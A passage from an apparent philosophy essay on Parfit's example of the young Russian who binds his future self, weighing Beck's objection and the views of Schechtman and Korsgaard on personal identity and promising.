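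In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that this principle undermines the example. If selves cannot commit one another, the young man has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. His wife has also aged, and if twenty years have made her a new self, she is not bound by her younger self's promise. Beck adds that she may no longer be married. Her wedding vows were also a promise, which held only until her husband's death, so if his change of ideals counts as a death, she is a widow and has no power to revoke anything.

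Parfit could reply that the wife has kept her ideals and so may be closely connected to the girl who promised. Beck allows for this, but points out that the husband has also kept many of his memories and traits. If her obligation partly survives, so does his right to release her from it, and nobody can say how to weigh one against the other. Parfit could also say that the document is not a promise. People who leave their money to charity deprive their heirs of it without promising anything on their behalf. But they are giving away what they own, and the young Russian owns nothing yet. He has a claim to give away the estate only if he is the man who will inherit it.

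The plan seems to depend on the identity that the young man asks his wife to disregard. If he and the landowner are the same man, he may sign away his own inheritance, but he may also change his mind and release her. Schechtman can explain why he is tempted both to rely on this identity and to disregard it. He thinks of himself as a lasting agent whose project will take years, but he also treats his future self as an opponent.

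The document can limit what the older man is able to do, but whether it should seems to depend on how he changed. Korsgaard holds that an agent survives great changes if they are his own doing. If the landowner spent years reading and arguing, and concluded that the peasants would do better under another scheme, he has revised the young man's ideals as an agent revises any plan, and his wife should listen to him. If he lost those ideals merely because he grew comfortable, her reluctance is easier to defend, though he can still object that he had no say, at forty-five, in which of his opinions counted as his own.
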